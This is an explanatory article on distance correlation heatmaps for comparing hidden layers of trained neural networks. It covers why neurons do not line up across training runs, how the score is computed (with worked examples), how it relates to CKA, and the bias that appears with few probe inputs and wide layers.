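# Distance correlation heatmaps for comparing the hidden layers of trained neural networks

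## Hidden layers and the problem of comparing two networks

A distance correlation heatmap is a grid whose rows are the layers of one trained neural network and whose columns are the layers of another. The colour of each cell shows how similar that pair of layers is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers use the heatmap to find the depths at which two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way.

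A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and outputs a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. The first layer works on the network's input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Each position in a layer's output list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. The length of the list is the layer's width.

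A network's weights start out random. A training algorithm then runs the network on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The random starting point is called the seed. Networks trained the same way from different seeds have different weights but often perform about equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image classifier from four seeds, and all four networks named the right object in between 58.65% and 58.84% of the photographs held back for testing. These similar scores do not show whether the networks work alike inside.

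The final outputs of two networks trained on the same classification task are easy to compare because each position stands for the same class in both. Neurons in hidden layers have no such shared labels. To compare hidden layers, researchers feed both networks the same probe inputs and record the activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's representation as the table of these activations, with one row per probe input and one column per neuron.

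### Why the columns do not line up

Row 40 belongs to the same probe input in both networks' activation tables, but column 40 may belong to neurons with different roles. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, does not change what the network computes. The order of the neurons is therefore arbitrary, and we shouldn't expect two training runs to produce the same one.

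An obvious remedy is to search for a reordering of one network's neurons that matches the other's. Li and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations on about 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They then correlated each neuron in one network with each neuron in the same layer of another, and used the correlations to pair them.

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts in the other network. The worst pairs had correlations near 0.3, even when several neurons could share one partner. Requiring one-to-one pairing made some matches even worse. Li and colleagues suggested a possible reason, which is that one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces where the other uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner.

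Close counterparts are rarer in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons respond consistently to the same inputs across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found 5.7% at the latest checkpoint examined, or 11.3% with a looser cutoff for a match and 2.4% with a stricter one. Setting the matching neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than setting all the others to zero.

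Reordering also works only if the two tables have the same number of columns. The network that Li and colleagues trained has 96 neurons in its first layer and 4,096 in two of the later ones (counting each image filter as one neuron). A heatmap of every pair of layers therefore requires comparing a 96-column table with a 4,096-column one.

A third obstacle is that the neuron may be the wrong thing to match. A feature is a property of the input that a network registers, such as the presence of fur or the truth of a sentence. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single feature can be spread over many neurons, possibly all of them. It then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons, and no single column contains it. Conversely, one neuron often responds to several unrelated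 features. Two networks can hold the same features but mix them into their neurons differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that in small test models, matching scores typically rose after separated features replaced the mixed neurons.

If each network mixes its features in its own way, one network's columns might be a rotated version of the other's. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points, one per probe input, so each new column blends the old ones while the distances between points stay the same. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested this on image networks trained from different seeds. Reordering one network's neurons produced a match well above chance. Rotating its table produced a better match, and allowing any linear map, including stretches, improved it only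 a little more.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asked how large the rotation is in language models. The test used nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model in which each layer adds its results to a running list of 512 numbers. Those 512 positions are the columns here. For each pair of copies McCann fitted the rotation R that brings one table closest to the other, then measured how far R lies from the rotation I that leaves everything in place. The squared distance works out as

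‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of columns and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, each of which shows how far an axis still points along itself. In a random rotation these entries nearly cancel, which leaves a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99.

A random reshuffling of the columns would give nearly the same distance, so the distance alone cannot distinguish a reshuffling from a random rotation. McCann therefore also searched for the reshuffling closest to each R and found it no closer than expected for a random rotation. McCann then compared finer properties of the fitted rotations with those of random ones and again found no difference.

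The fitting procedure returns a rotation for any two tables, so how well the rotated tables agree has to be checked separately. McCann checked this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features. An autoencoder trained on one copy did worse than a constant guess on the deeper layers of another, but reconstructed 85–99% of the variance after the rotation. Good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features, because random noise with the right mean and spread scored 94–98% in a much smaller test model. A stricter check is whether each feature responds to the same pieces of text in both copies. With the rotation, the average correlation between features rose from almost nothing to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Rotation accounts for much of the difference between the copies but leaves a good deal unexplained. In a companion post,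 *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann invites scrutiny of the random-rotation claim in particular and notes that nobody has yet tried the experiment on models with ten billion weights or more.

Newer evidence suggests that the columns are not completely arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues matched individual neurons between a Pythia model with 160 million weights and various other language models, using 627 sentences as probe inputs. The average correlation between matched neurons was 0.27 with the columns as trained and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it appeared in every pair of models. The columns matter more in image networks. For one network design that Kapoor and colleagues tested, the best-matching layer scored 0.72 before a random rotation, and no layer scored above 0.58 after it.

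### Comparing arrangements instead of neurons

Rotating a table changes every column but not the distance between any two rows. Reordering the columns also preserves these distances. This suggests that we can avoid the matching problem by comparing how the two layers arrange the probe inputs relative to one another.

Take three probe inputs, two cats and a truck, and two layers of different width. The activations below are invented for the purpose.

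| Probe input | Layer A, neuron 1 | Layer A, neuron 2 | Layer B, neuron 1 | Layer B, neuron 2 | Layer B, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Truck | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Comparing the layers column by column is not very informative, because layer B has one more neuron than layer A and the first neurons of the two layers have a correlation of −0.5. We can instead treat each row as a point and measure the straight-line distance between every two points.

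| Pair of inputs | Distance in layer A | Distance in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First cat and second cat | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| First cat and truck | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| Second cat and truck | 4.24 | 12.73 |

Both layers place the cats close together and the truck far away, and every distance in layer B is three times the corresponding distance in layer A. Distance correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so this pair of layers gets the maximum score of 1. If layer B had placed the second cat beside the truck, the score would have been lower.

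A layer's distance matrix contains the distance between every pair of probe inputs. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so 1,000 probe inputs give a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whether the layer has 96 neurons or 4,096. The matrices of any two layers therefore line up cell by cell, without any need to match neurons.

Some evidence also suggests that arrangements change less between seeds than individual numbers do. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), another survey, cites work from 2023 in which the coordinates of inputs varied between training runs while the angles between them held steady. However, comparing arrangements discards whatever the individual neurons have in common. De Varda and colleagues make this criticism of all scores that ignore rotation. In the figures above, the loss is slight for language models and larger for image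 networks.

### Where the methods came from

Comparing arrangements comes from neuroscience. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis, which builds a table of similarities between all pairs of stimuli for each of two systems and then correlates the tables.

Research on artificial networks began with neuron matching in 2015 and moved on to canonical correlation analysis in 2017. This older statistical method finds a weighted mixture of neurons in each layer so that the two mixtures rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then finds further pairs of mixtures, each unrelated to the earlier ones. Raghu and colleagues averaged the correlations after removing minor variation. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) gave more weight to the mixtures that account for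 more of a layer's activity.

Basic canonical correlation ignores any reversible linear change to a table, including one that stretches some directions and squashes others. Raghu and colleagues thought this was right because the next layer could undo such a change. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed in 2019. They pointed out, as Klabunde and colleagues recount, that a score of this kind can treat very different representations as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are probe inputs. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which returned to comparing tables of similarities between inputs and is now the most widely used score of its type.

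Székely and colleagues introduced distance correlation in 2007 as a general statistic. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) describes it as covering both linear and nonlinear relationships between two sets of variables. Zhen, Meng and colleagues applied it to comparing deep networks in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning* (2022). They valued it because it works for layers of different widths and because, in theory, it equals zero only when the two sets of variables are independent. They also used it during training, for example to push two image classifiers towards different features so that a doctored image that fools one is less likely to fool the other. Their paper won the best paper award at that year's European Conference on Computer Vision, but most published maps of layer similarity still use CKA or another related score.

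## How distance correlation scores a pair of layers

Two layers that receive the same probe inputs have distance matrices of the same size, and distance correlation reduces the two matrices to one number. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced this method for measurements of any kind. The calculation takes two tables with matching rows, here the activations of the two layers, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

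### From activations to a score

Call the two layers X and Y, and number the probe inputs from 1 to n. Let xₖ be the list of activations that layer X produces for input k, and yₖ the list from layer Y. The calculation begins with the straight-line distance between every two inputs in each layer:

aₖₗ = ‖xₖ − xₗ‖

bₖₗ = ‖yₖ − yₗ‖

The double bars stand for length, found by subtracting the two lists neuron by neuron, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

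The next step is double centring. Let āₖ be the average of row k of layer X's distance matrix, and ā the average of the whole matrix:

āₖ = (1/n) Σₗ aₖₗ

ā = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ aₖₗ

The matrix is symmetric, so column l has the same average as row l. Each centred cell is the distance minus its row average and its column average, plus the overall average:

Aₖₗ = aₖₗ − āₖ − āₗ + ā

The same steps turn layer Y's distances bₖₗ into Bₖₗ. Every row and column of a centred matrix sums to zero. A cell is positive when its two inputs lie farther apart than expected from their average distances to all the inputs, and negative when they lie closer together than expected.

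Multiplying the two centred matrices cell by cell and averaging gives the squared distance covariance:

dCov²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ Aₖₗ Bₖₗ

A cell adds to this total when the two inputs are unusually far apart in both layers, or unusually close together in both. It subtracts when they are unusually far apart in one layer and unusually close together in the other. Székely and colleagues prove that the total is never negative.

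The size of the covariance depends on the units of the activations, so the calculation divides it by what each layer scores against itself:

dVar²(X) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ Aₖₗ²

dCor²(X, Y) = dCov²(X, Y) / √(dVar²(X) × dVar²(Y))

If a layer gives identical activations for every probe input, its dVar² is zero, so the division is impossible and the score is 0 by convention. Finally, taking the square root gives the distance correlation, dCor.

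Because the cells of a centred matrix average zero, dCor² is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the cells of the two centred matrices. Despite its exponent, it must be squared again to give the share of variation that one matrix accounts for in the other. If dCor² is 0.9, a rescaled copy of one centred matrix accounts for 81% of the variation in the other.

### A worked example

This example compares two small layers on four probe inputs. Layer X has one neuron, with activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the inputs lie along a line. Layer Y has two neurons, with activations (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), so the inputs lie at the corners of a square, in order around its edge.

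On the line, neighbours are 1 apart and the two ends are 3 apart. The row averages are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and the overall average is 1.25. The centred cell for inputs 1 and 4 is therefore 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.25 = 1.25. The full centred matrix for the line is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Input 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
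| Input 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Input 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |

On the square, the sides have length 1 and the diagonals √2, or about 1.414. Every corner has the same average distance, 0.854, so centring simply subtracts 0.854 from every cell:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −0.854 | 0.146 | 0.561 | 0.146 |
| Input 2 | 0.146 | −0.854 | 0.146 | 0.561 |
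| Input 3 | 0.561 | 0.146 | −0.854 | 0.146 |
| Input 4 | 0.146 | 0.561 | 0.146 | −0.854 |

The products of matching cells add up to 6.243. Dividing by 16 gives a dCov² of 0.390. The same calculation for each layer with itself gives a dVar² of 0.8125 for the line and 0.271 for the square. The rest is arithmetic:

dCor² = 0.390 / √(0.8125 × 0.271) = 0.831

dCor = √0.831 = 0.911

These scores are high for a line compared with a square. Both layers place inputs 1 and 3 far apart, and also inputs 2 and 4. The layers differ on inputs 1 and 4, which are the two ends of the line but neighbours on the square.

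Part of the score comes from having only four inputs. The four cells on the main diagonal compare each input with itself and supply 4.27 of the 6.24. Even the lowest-scoring way of assigning the inputs to the corners of the square gives a dCor² of 0.610. A bias-corrected version of the score leaves out the main diagonal and changes the centring.

### Papers that report the square

Some papers leave out the final square root and still call the result distance correlation. A reader who doesn't check the formula may think that 0.831 in one paper and 0.911 in another show different levels of dependence, when 0.911 is just the square root of about 0.831.

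Papers differ on whether they report distance correlation or its square. *CoMFLP* (2023), which uses scores between layers to choose which ones to remove from speech recognition networks, takes the square root. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the formula for the squared distance correlation and labels it as squared. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. They also use the squared formula, but call the result dCor. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, likewise omit the square root from a score they call distance correlation.

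Both versions can appear in the same paper. Zhen and colleagues define distance correlation with a square root, but leave the root out of the formula they give for networks to minimise during training.

Taking the square root of dCor² doesn't change which of two cells is brighter, but it does change the contrast. A dCor of 0.9 becomes 0.81 when squared, 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. A map of dCor therefore looks brighter than a map of dCor² for the same activations, and its weak cells look less weak. A cutoff such as "above 0.8" is stricter on the dCor² map. If a paper reports only a mean dCor² over several pairs of networks, readers can't recover the mean dCor exactly, because the root of an average is not generally the average of the roots.

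### Changes that leave the score alone

The score uses only distances, so rotating a layer's activations or reordering its neurons doesn't change it. Reflections, such as flipping the sign of one neuron, and shifts, which add the same number to a neuron's activation for every input, don't change it either. A neuron with the same output for every probe input also has no effect on the score.

Uniform rescaling does change the distances, but it multiplies all of them by the same factor, which the normalisation cancels. If C is a rotation or reflection, a is a fixed list of numbers and b is any number other than zero, layer X's table can change as

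X → a + bXC

without any effect on its score with another layer. Layer Y's table can change in the same way, with its own a, b and C.

Rescaling only some of the neurons can change the score. Stretching the first axis of the square tenfold moves its corners to (0,0), (0,1), (10,1) and (10,0). The short sides are still 1 long, but the long sides are now 10 and the diagonals 10.05, so the four inputs form two tight pairs. Between the original square and the stretched one, dCor² is 0.728 and dCor is 0.853.

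The stretch loses no information, because the next layer could divide the first neuron's activation by ten and recover the original square exactly. Deleting the second neuron does lose information, because it makes inputs 1 and 2 identical, as well as inputs 3 and 4, and no later layer can separate them. The layer without the second neuron has a dCor² of 0.679 with the original square, not far below the stretched square's 0.728. As the stretch increases, the stretched square's score falls towards 0.679, because the second neuron's contribution to the distances becomes negligible. A low score is therefore not evidence that one layer contains information the other lacks.

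Repeating a neuron has the same effect as stretching its activations. If a layer contains 100 copies of the first neuron and one of the second, the distances between inputs are the same as if the layer had one copy of each and the first neuron's activations were multiplied by ten. In a wide layer, a property of the input that many neurons respond to therefore affects the distances more than an equally well-defined property that only one neuron responds to.

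Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should reflect such changes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that it should, because the relative size of directions is a real property of a trained network.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, is itself sensitive to stretching because it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions, so the distances are also similar across networks.

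This is a good reason for a measure to be sensitive to stretching when comparing what training produces. It is a weaker reason when studying what later layers could extract, since they may rely heavily on a direction in which activations vary little.

Székely and colleagues also describe a version of distance correlation that ignores stretching. It rescales each table so that the activations vary equally in every direction before computing the distances. The stretched square would again score 1 with the original. This version shares canonical correlation's weakness with wide layers. With n inputs and n − 1 neurons, the rescaling usually places every input at the same distance from every other, whatever the layer has learned.

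Preprocessing the activations can also affect the score. Subtracting each neuron's average has no effect, because it shifts every point by the same amount. Dividing each neuron's activations by their spread stretches some axes more than others, which can change the distances between points. Edamadaka and colleagues scale each input's activations so that the largest equals 1. This rescales different inputs by different factors, which can also change the distances. Two papers that preprocess activations differently may therefore get different scores from the same formula and the same layers.

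### What a score of 1 requires

A perfect score requires the two layers to match up to the changes that the score ignores. Székely and colleagues prove that if the dCor of two tables is 1, then

Y = a + bXC

with a, b and C as before. The proof is short. Since dCor² is a correlation between the cells of two centred matrices, it can only reach 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, A = εB for some positive number ε. Undoing the centring gives

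aₖₗ = εbₖₗ + dₖ + dₗ

where dₖ and dₗ are numbers that depend on one input each. The distance from an input to itself is zero in both layers, so setting l equal to k leaves 0 = 2dₖ. Every dₖ is therefore zero, and all the distances in one layer are ε times those in the other. Two sets of points with proportional distances have the same shape, and a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a uniform rescaling will carry one onto the other.

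The two layers can have different widths. In the earlier example with two cats and a truck, a two-neuron layer and a three-neuron layer scored 1 because the three points formed the same triangle in both. When layers of different widths score 1, the wider layer's points must lie in a flat region with no more dimensions than the narrower layer has.

Edamadaka and colleagues describe a perfect score more loosely, writing that as dCor approaches 1, "one embedding becomes a monotonic function of the other". An embedding is a model's list of activations for an input, and a monotonic function is one that always rises or always falls. For two single neurons, the statement is true but too weak, since a score of 1 requires a straight-line relation. Readers may also wrongly assume the converse, that any monotonic relation scores 1.

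To see why, compare a neuron with activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 with another whose activations are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The second always rises with the first, and each determines the other exactly. Their dCor² is 0.726 and their dCor 0.852. The first neuron spaces the inputs evenly, while the second crowds three of them together and places the fourth far away. Székely and Rizzo (2014), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, note that changing coordinates monotonically, for example by replacing values with their ranks, can change the score. (The same paper introduces partial distance correlation, which removes what a third distance matrix explains.)

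Two layers can also score below 1 when each completely determines the other. The stretched square and the original determine each other, but they score 0.853 even with the square root taken. A score below 1 can therefore reflect a difference in geometry between two layers that carry the same information.

### What a score of 0 means

At the other end of the scale, Székely and colleagues proved a result about the whole population of possible inputs, of which the probe inputs are a sample. Suppose we draw three inputs at random and independently. Let X, X′ and X″ be the activations of the first layer on the three inputs, and Y, Y′ and Y″ those of the second. Call the distance between X and X′ u, the distance between Y and Y′ v, and the distance between Y and Y″ v′. With E standing for the average over all such draws, the population version of squared distance covariance is

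dCov²(X, Y) = E[uv] + E[u] E[v] − 2E[uv′]

This form requires the squared activations to have a finite average. If the layers' activations are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, each of the three terms, before its coefficient, equals E[u] E[v]. The coefficients are 1, 1 and −2, so the total is zero.

The converse is harder to prove and more useful. Székely and colleagues describe each layer's activations by a characteristic function, a transform that determines a probability distribution completely. Write f_X and f_Y for the two layers' functions and f_XY for the function of both together. The layers are independent exactly when f_XY(t, s) = f_X(t) f_Y(s) for every t and s. Squared distance covariance measures the total violation of this equality:

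dCov²(X, Y) = ∫ |f_XY(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds

w(t, s) = 1 / (c_p c_q ‖t‖^(1+p) ‖s‖^(1+q))

Here p and q are the widths of the layers, and c_p and c_q are constants that depend only on the widths. The weight w is positive everywhere, so the integral is zero only if the equality holds. Székely and colleagues show that a weight with a finite total could give scores arbitrarily close to zero for variables that are dependent but uncorrelated. Their weight avoids this and reduces the integral to the simple formula with distances.

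Ordinary correlation can be zero even when one variable depends entirely on another. Suppose one neuron outputs −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second outputs the square of the first. Their ordinary correlation is zero because the second output rises equally as the first moves away from zero in either direction. Their population dCor² is 0.316, which gives a dCor of 0.562. Zhen and colleagues give a similar example, a parabola blurred by random noise, where the ordinary correlation can be small while the distance correlation stays meaningful.

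For a noisy straight-line relation, distance correlation runs slightly below the ordinary kind. If two neurons follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation ρ, Székely and colleagues give the exact value:

dCor² = [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) − ρ arcsin(ρ/2) − √(4 − ρ²) + 1] / (1 + π/3 − √3)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a dCor of 0.454, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.868. The ratio of dCor to the absolute correlation never falls below about 0.891. A curved relation can have a dCor above zero even when ordinary correlation misses it, but its dCor stays below 1 even without noise.

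The guarantee about zero has limited use for comparing networks, because almost any pair of layers should have a population score above zero. Both layers process the same inputs. If the first layer gives every input different activations, those activations identify the input, and the input determines the second layer's activations. The second layer is then a function of the first, so the two cannot be independent unless the second is constant. This holds even for networks with random weights, so only the size of the score is informative.

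In practice, scores measured on a finite set of probe inputs are never exactly zero. A score of zero would require every activation pattern in one layer to occur in the same proportions alongside every pattern in the other. This is impossible if all n inputs have distinct activations in both layers, because that would require n² combinations and the inputs supply only n. Klabunde and colleagues' statement that a distance correlation of zero indicates independence therefore applies to the population value.

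### The relation to CKA

Most published maps use centred kernel alignment, so it matters how closely that score is related to distance correlation. The link becomes visible if we replace every distance with its square. The squared distance between two inputs expands to

‖xₖ − xₗ‖² = ‖xₖ‖² + ‖xₗ‖² − 2 xₖ·xₗ

where xₖ·xₗ is the dot product, the sum over neurons of one activation times the other. The first term depends only on k and the second only on l. Double centring removes both, since subtracting row and column averages wipes out anything constant along a row or a column. What remains is −2 times the centred dot product. The factor of −2 appears in both layers and cancels in the normalisation.

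Write K for layer X's table of dot products and L for layer Y's, and mark the centred versions with a tilde. The result is

Σₖ Σₗ K̃ₖₗ L̃ₖₗ / √(Σₖ Σₗ K̃ₖₗ² × Σₖ Σₗ L̃ₖₗ²)

which is linear CKA, the usual form of the score. For the line and the square it equals 0.566, compared with a dCor² of 0.831. Squaring the distances makes the disagreement about inputs 1 and 4 count for more. On the line their squared distance is 9, the largest in the matrix, while on the square they are still neighbours.

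The connection also works in the other direction. CKA accepts any kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and meets certain mathematical conditions. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed how to build a kernel out of distances:

k(x, x′) = ½ (‖x‖^q + ‖x′‖^q − ‖x − x′‖^q), with 0 < q ≤ 2

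When q is 2, this is the dot product. When q is 1, double centring again removes the first two terms and leaves −½ times the centred distance matrix, so CKA with this kernel equals dCor². Linear CKA and dCor² therefore differ only in the power to which they raise the distances. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove the same equivalence for whole populations, where squared distance covariance is four times the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, the quantity that CKA normalises.

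Linear CKA shares this form, so it also ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Like distance correlation, it changes under uneven stretching. Stretching the square lowers its linear CKA with the original from 1 to 0.714. Kornblith and colleagues designed the score not to be invariant to every reversible linear change, so Zhen and colleagues are mistaken when they list that invariance among its advantages. The table compares various layers with the original square.

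| Layer compared with the square | dCor² | dCor | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square after a shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.566 |
| Square with its first axis stretched tenfold | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.714 |
| Square without its second neuron | 0.679 | 0.824 | 0.707 |

By distance correlation, the line is more similar to the square than the stretched square is, but linear CKA ranks the line last. The two scores can therefore disagree about which of two cells is brighter, despite their mathematical link. This example has only four points, so it doesn't show whether they disagree in real networks.

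A score of 0 on linear CKA also doesn't guarantee independence. For two single neurons, linear CKA is the square of their ordinary correlation, so the neuron and its square in the earlier example score 0, although their dCor² is 0.316. Székely and colleagues' result that a score of 0 implies independence holds for powers of distance below 2 but fails at 2 itself.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of kernel often matters little. Kornblith and colleagues tried both the dot product and a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and got similar results in most experiments. Using CKA, they could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers, unlike later ones, are similar even in networks trained on different datasets. These findings are the most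 likely to carry over to distance correlation, because they concern large contrasts between layers and rest on properties that it shares with CKA.

Exact levels, cutoffs and close rankings are much less likely to carry over. Findings that depend on a few probe inputs with extreme activations also need checking, since squaring gives the largest distances extra weight. Sejdinovic and colleagues tested how the power affects the detection of dependence in artificial data. Lower powers were better at detecting fine-grained relations, and they concluded that a power of 1 is a reasonable default but was not the most sensitive choice on either of their two independence benchmarks. They were testing whether two variables were related, which is a different task from ranking layers, but their results show that versions of the measure with different powers respond to different kinds of structure.

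Edamadaka and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, though with a score less closely related to distance correlation. They compared the last hidden layers of pairs of models using dCor² and a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. On small molecules, the two scores rose and fell together closely. But they differed on which of two other kinds of input the models appeared to represent more alike. The CKA variant was higher on materials similar to those most of the atom-based models had trained on, whereas distance correlation was higher on larger molecules unlike those materials.

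## Errors from too few inputs and too many neurons

The ordinary distance correlation formula can give two unrelated layers a score close to 1, when the score should be close to 0. The error grows as the layers get wider and shrinks as researchers add probe inputs. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris, 2025) describes this as a small-sample bias that inflates the score when the true correlation is zero.

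### Why unrelated layers can score near 1

The bias comes from the main diagonal of the distance matrix. Every input is at distance zero from itself, so after centring, the diagonal cells are negative in any layer whose activations vary. The product of two negative cells is positive, which raises the score whether or not the layers are related. The population formula has no such term because its inputs are drawn independently, so an input is never paired with itself.

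Adding probe inputs reduces the diagonal's influence, since n inputs give n diagonal cells and n² − n others. Adding neurons increases it. Suppose a layer has d independent neurons, each with normally distributed activations of variance 1. The squared distance between two inputs is then a sum of d independent terms, with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The distance averages about √(2d), and its standard deviation is about 1/√(2d) of that average, which is about 7% with 100 neurons and 0.7% with 10,000.

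In the limit, every two inputs are the same distance c apart. Each row of the distance matrix contains one zero and n − 1 copies of c, so every row average and the overall average equal c(n − 1)/n. Double centring gives

Aₖₖ = −c(n − 1)/n

Aₖₗ = c/n, for k ≠ l

A second layer with a common distance c′ gives the same matrix with c′ in place of c. One centred matrix is a multiple of the other, so the score is exactly 1. This score correctly describes the geometry, because any two sets of n equidistant points have the same shape, but that shape contains no information about the inputs.

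Real layers fall short of this limit. For two unrelated layers with p and q independent normal neurons, the same reasoning gives an approximate score of

dCor² ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/4p)(1 + n/4q))

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a similar approximation for linear CKA, with (n + 1)/p and (n + 1)/q in place of n/4p and n/4q. The table shows both approximations for unrelated layers of equal width and 1,000 probe inputs.

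| Neurons in each layer | dCor² | dCor | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Distance correlation has the larger bias because distances vary proportionally less than their squares, so the diagonal has more influence. Trained layers should have less bias than the table shows, because their neurons are correlated. The bias depends on the effective number of independent directions, which is the square of the neurons' summed variances divided by the sum of all their squared covariances. If two layers of 4,096 neurons each had 50 effective directions, the expected dCor² would be about 0.17.

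Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. The approximation gives a linear CKA of 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. They then compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. CKA increased through the layers of both networks, even after the researchers shuffled which recording went with which picture. A heatmap can therefore show a gradient even when the paired rows are unrelated.

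*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) provides indirect evidence that the diagonal is responsible. On unrelated random data, linear CKA rose steadily with width, while representational similarity analysis, which correlates only the distances between different inputs, stayed near zero.

The bias also affects layers that have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that share part of their activations and each add independent noise. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA tends to 1 as the layers widen, however weak the shared part is. Distance correlation also tends to 1, because the inputs become equidistant in both layers.

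### The bias-corrected score

Székely and Rizzo remove the bias by changing the centring. Their version, called U-centring, sets every diagonal cell to zero and computes the others as

Ãₖₗ = aₖₗ − (1/(n − 2)) Σⱼ aₖⱼ − (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ aᵢₗ + (1/((n − 1)(n − 2))) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

The new estimate of squared distance covariance is

(1/(n(n − 3))) Σₖ≠ₗ Ãₖₗ B̃ₖₗ

The corrected estimate of squared distance covariance needs at least four inputs, and Székely and Rizzo prove that its average over random samples equals the population value. Normalising it as before gives the bias-corrected dCor², which can be negative and so doesn't always have a real square root.

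For an equidistant matrix, each row sums to c(n − 1) and the whole matrix to cn(n − 1). Every cell off the diagonal therefore becomes

Ãₖₗ = c − 2c(n − 1)/(n − 2) + cn/(n − 2) = 0

The score is then 0 by convention, because nothing is left to compare. By the same calculation, adding a constant to every distance between different inputs doesn't change the U-centred matrix. In a wide layer with many independent neurons, these distances are roughly a constant plus small variations. U-centring removes the constant, so the score compares only the variations.

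In the earlier example of the line and the square, U-centring the line gives −0.667 for inputs 1 and 2 and for inputs 3 and 4, and 0.333 for the other four pairs. The square has −0.138 for each side and 0.276 for each diagonal. Over the six pairs, the products add up to 0.276, and the squares add up to 1.333 for the line and 0.229 for the square:

bias-corrected dCor² = 0.276 / √(1.333 × 0.229) = 0.500

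The ordinary dCor² was 0.831.

The correction makes a score of 1 less informative. The proof that a perfect score requires proportional distances relied on the diagonal cells, which U-centring discards. Suppose a three-neuron layer places inputs 1 and 2 at distance 1 from each other, inputs 3 and 4 also at distance 1, and every other pair at distance 2. Its U-centred matrix is identical to the line's, so the two layers have a bias-corrected score of 1, even though inputs 1 and 4 are 3 apart on the line and only 2 apart in the new layer.

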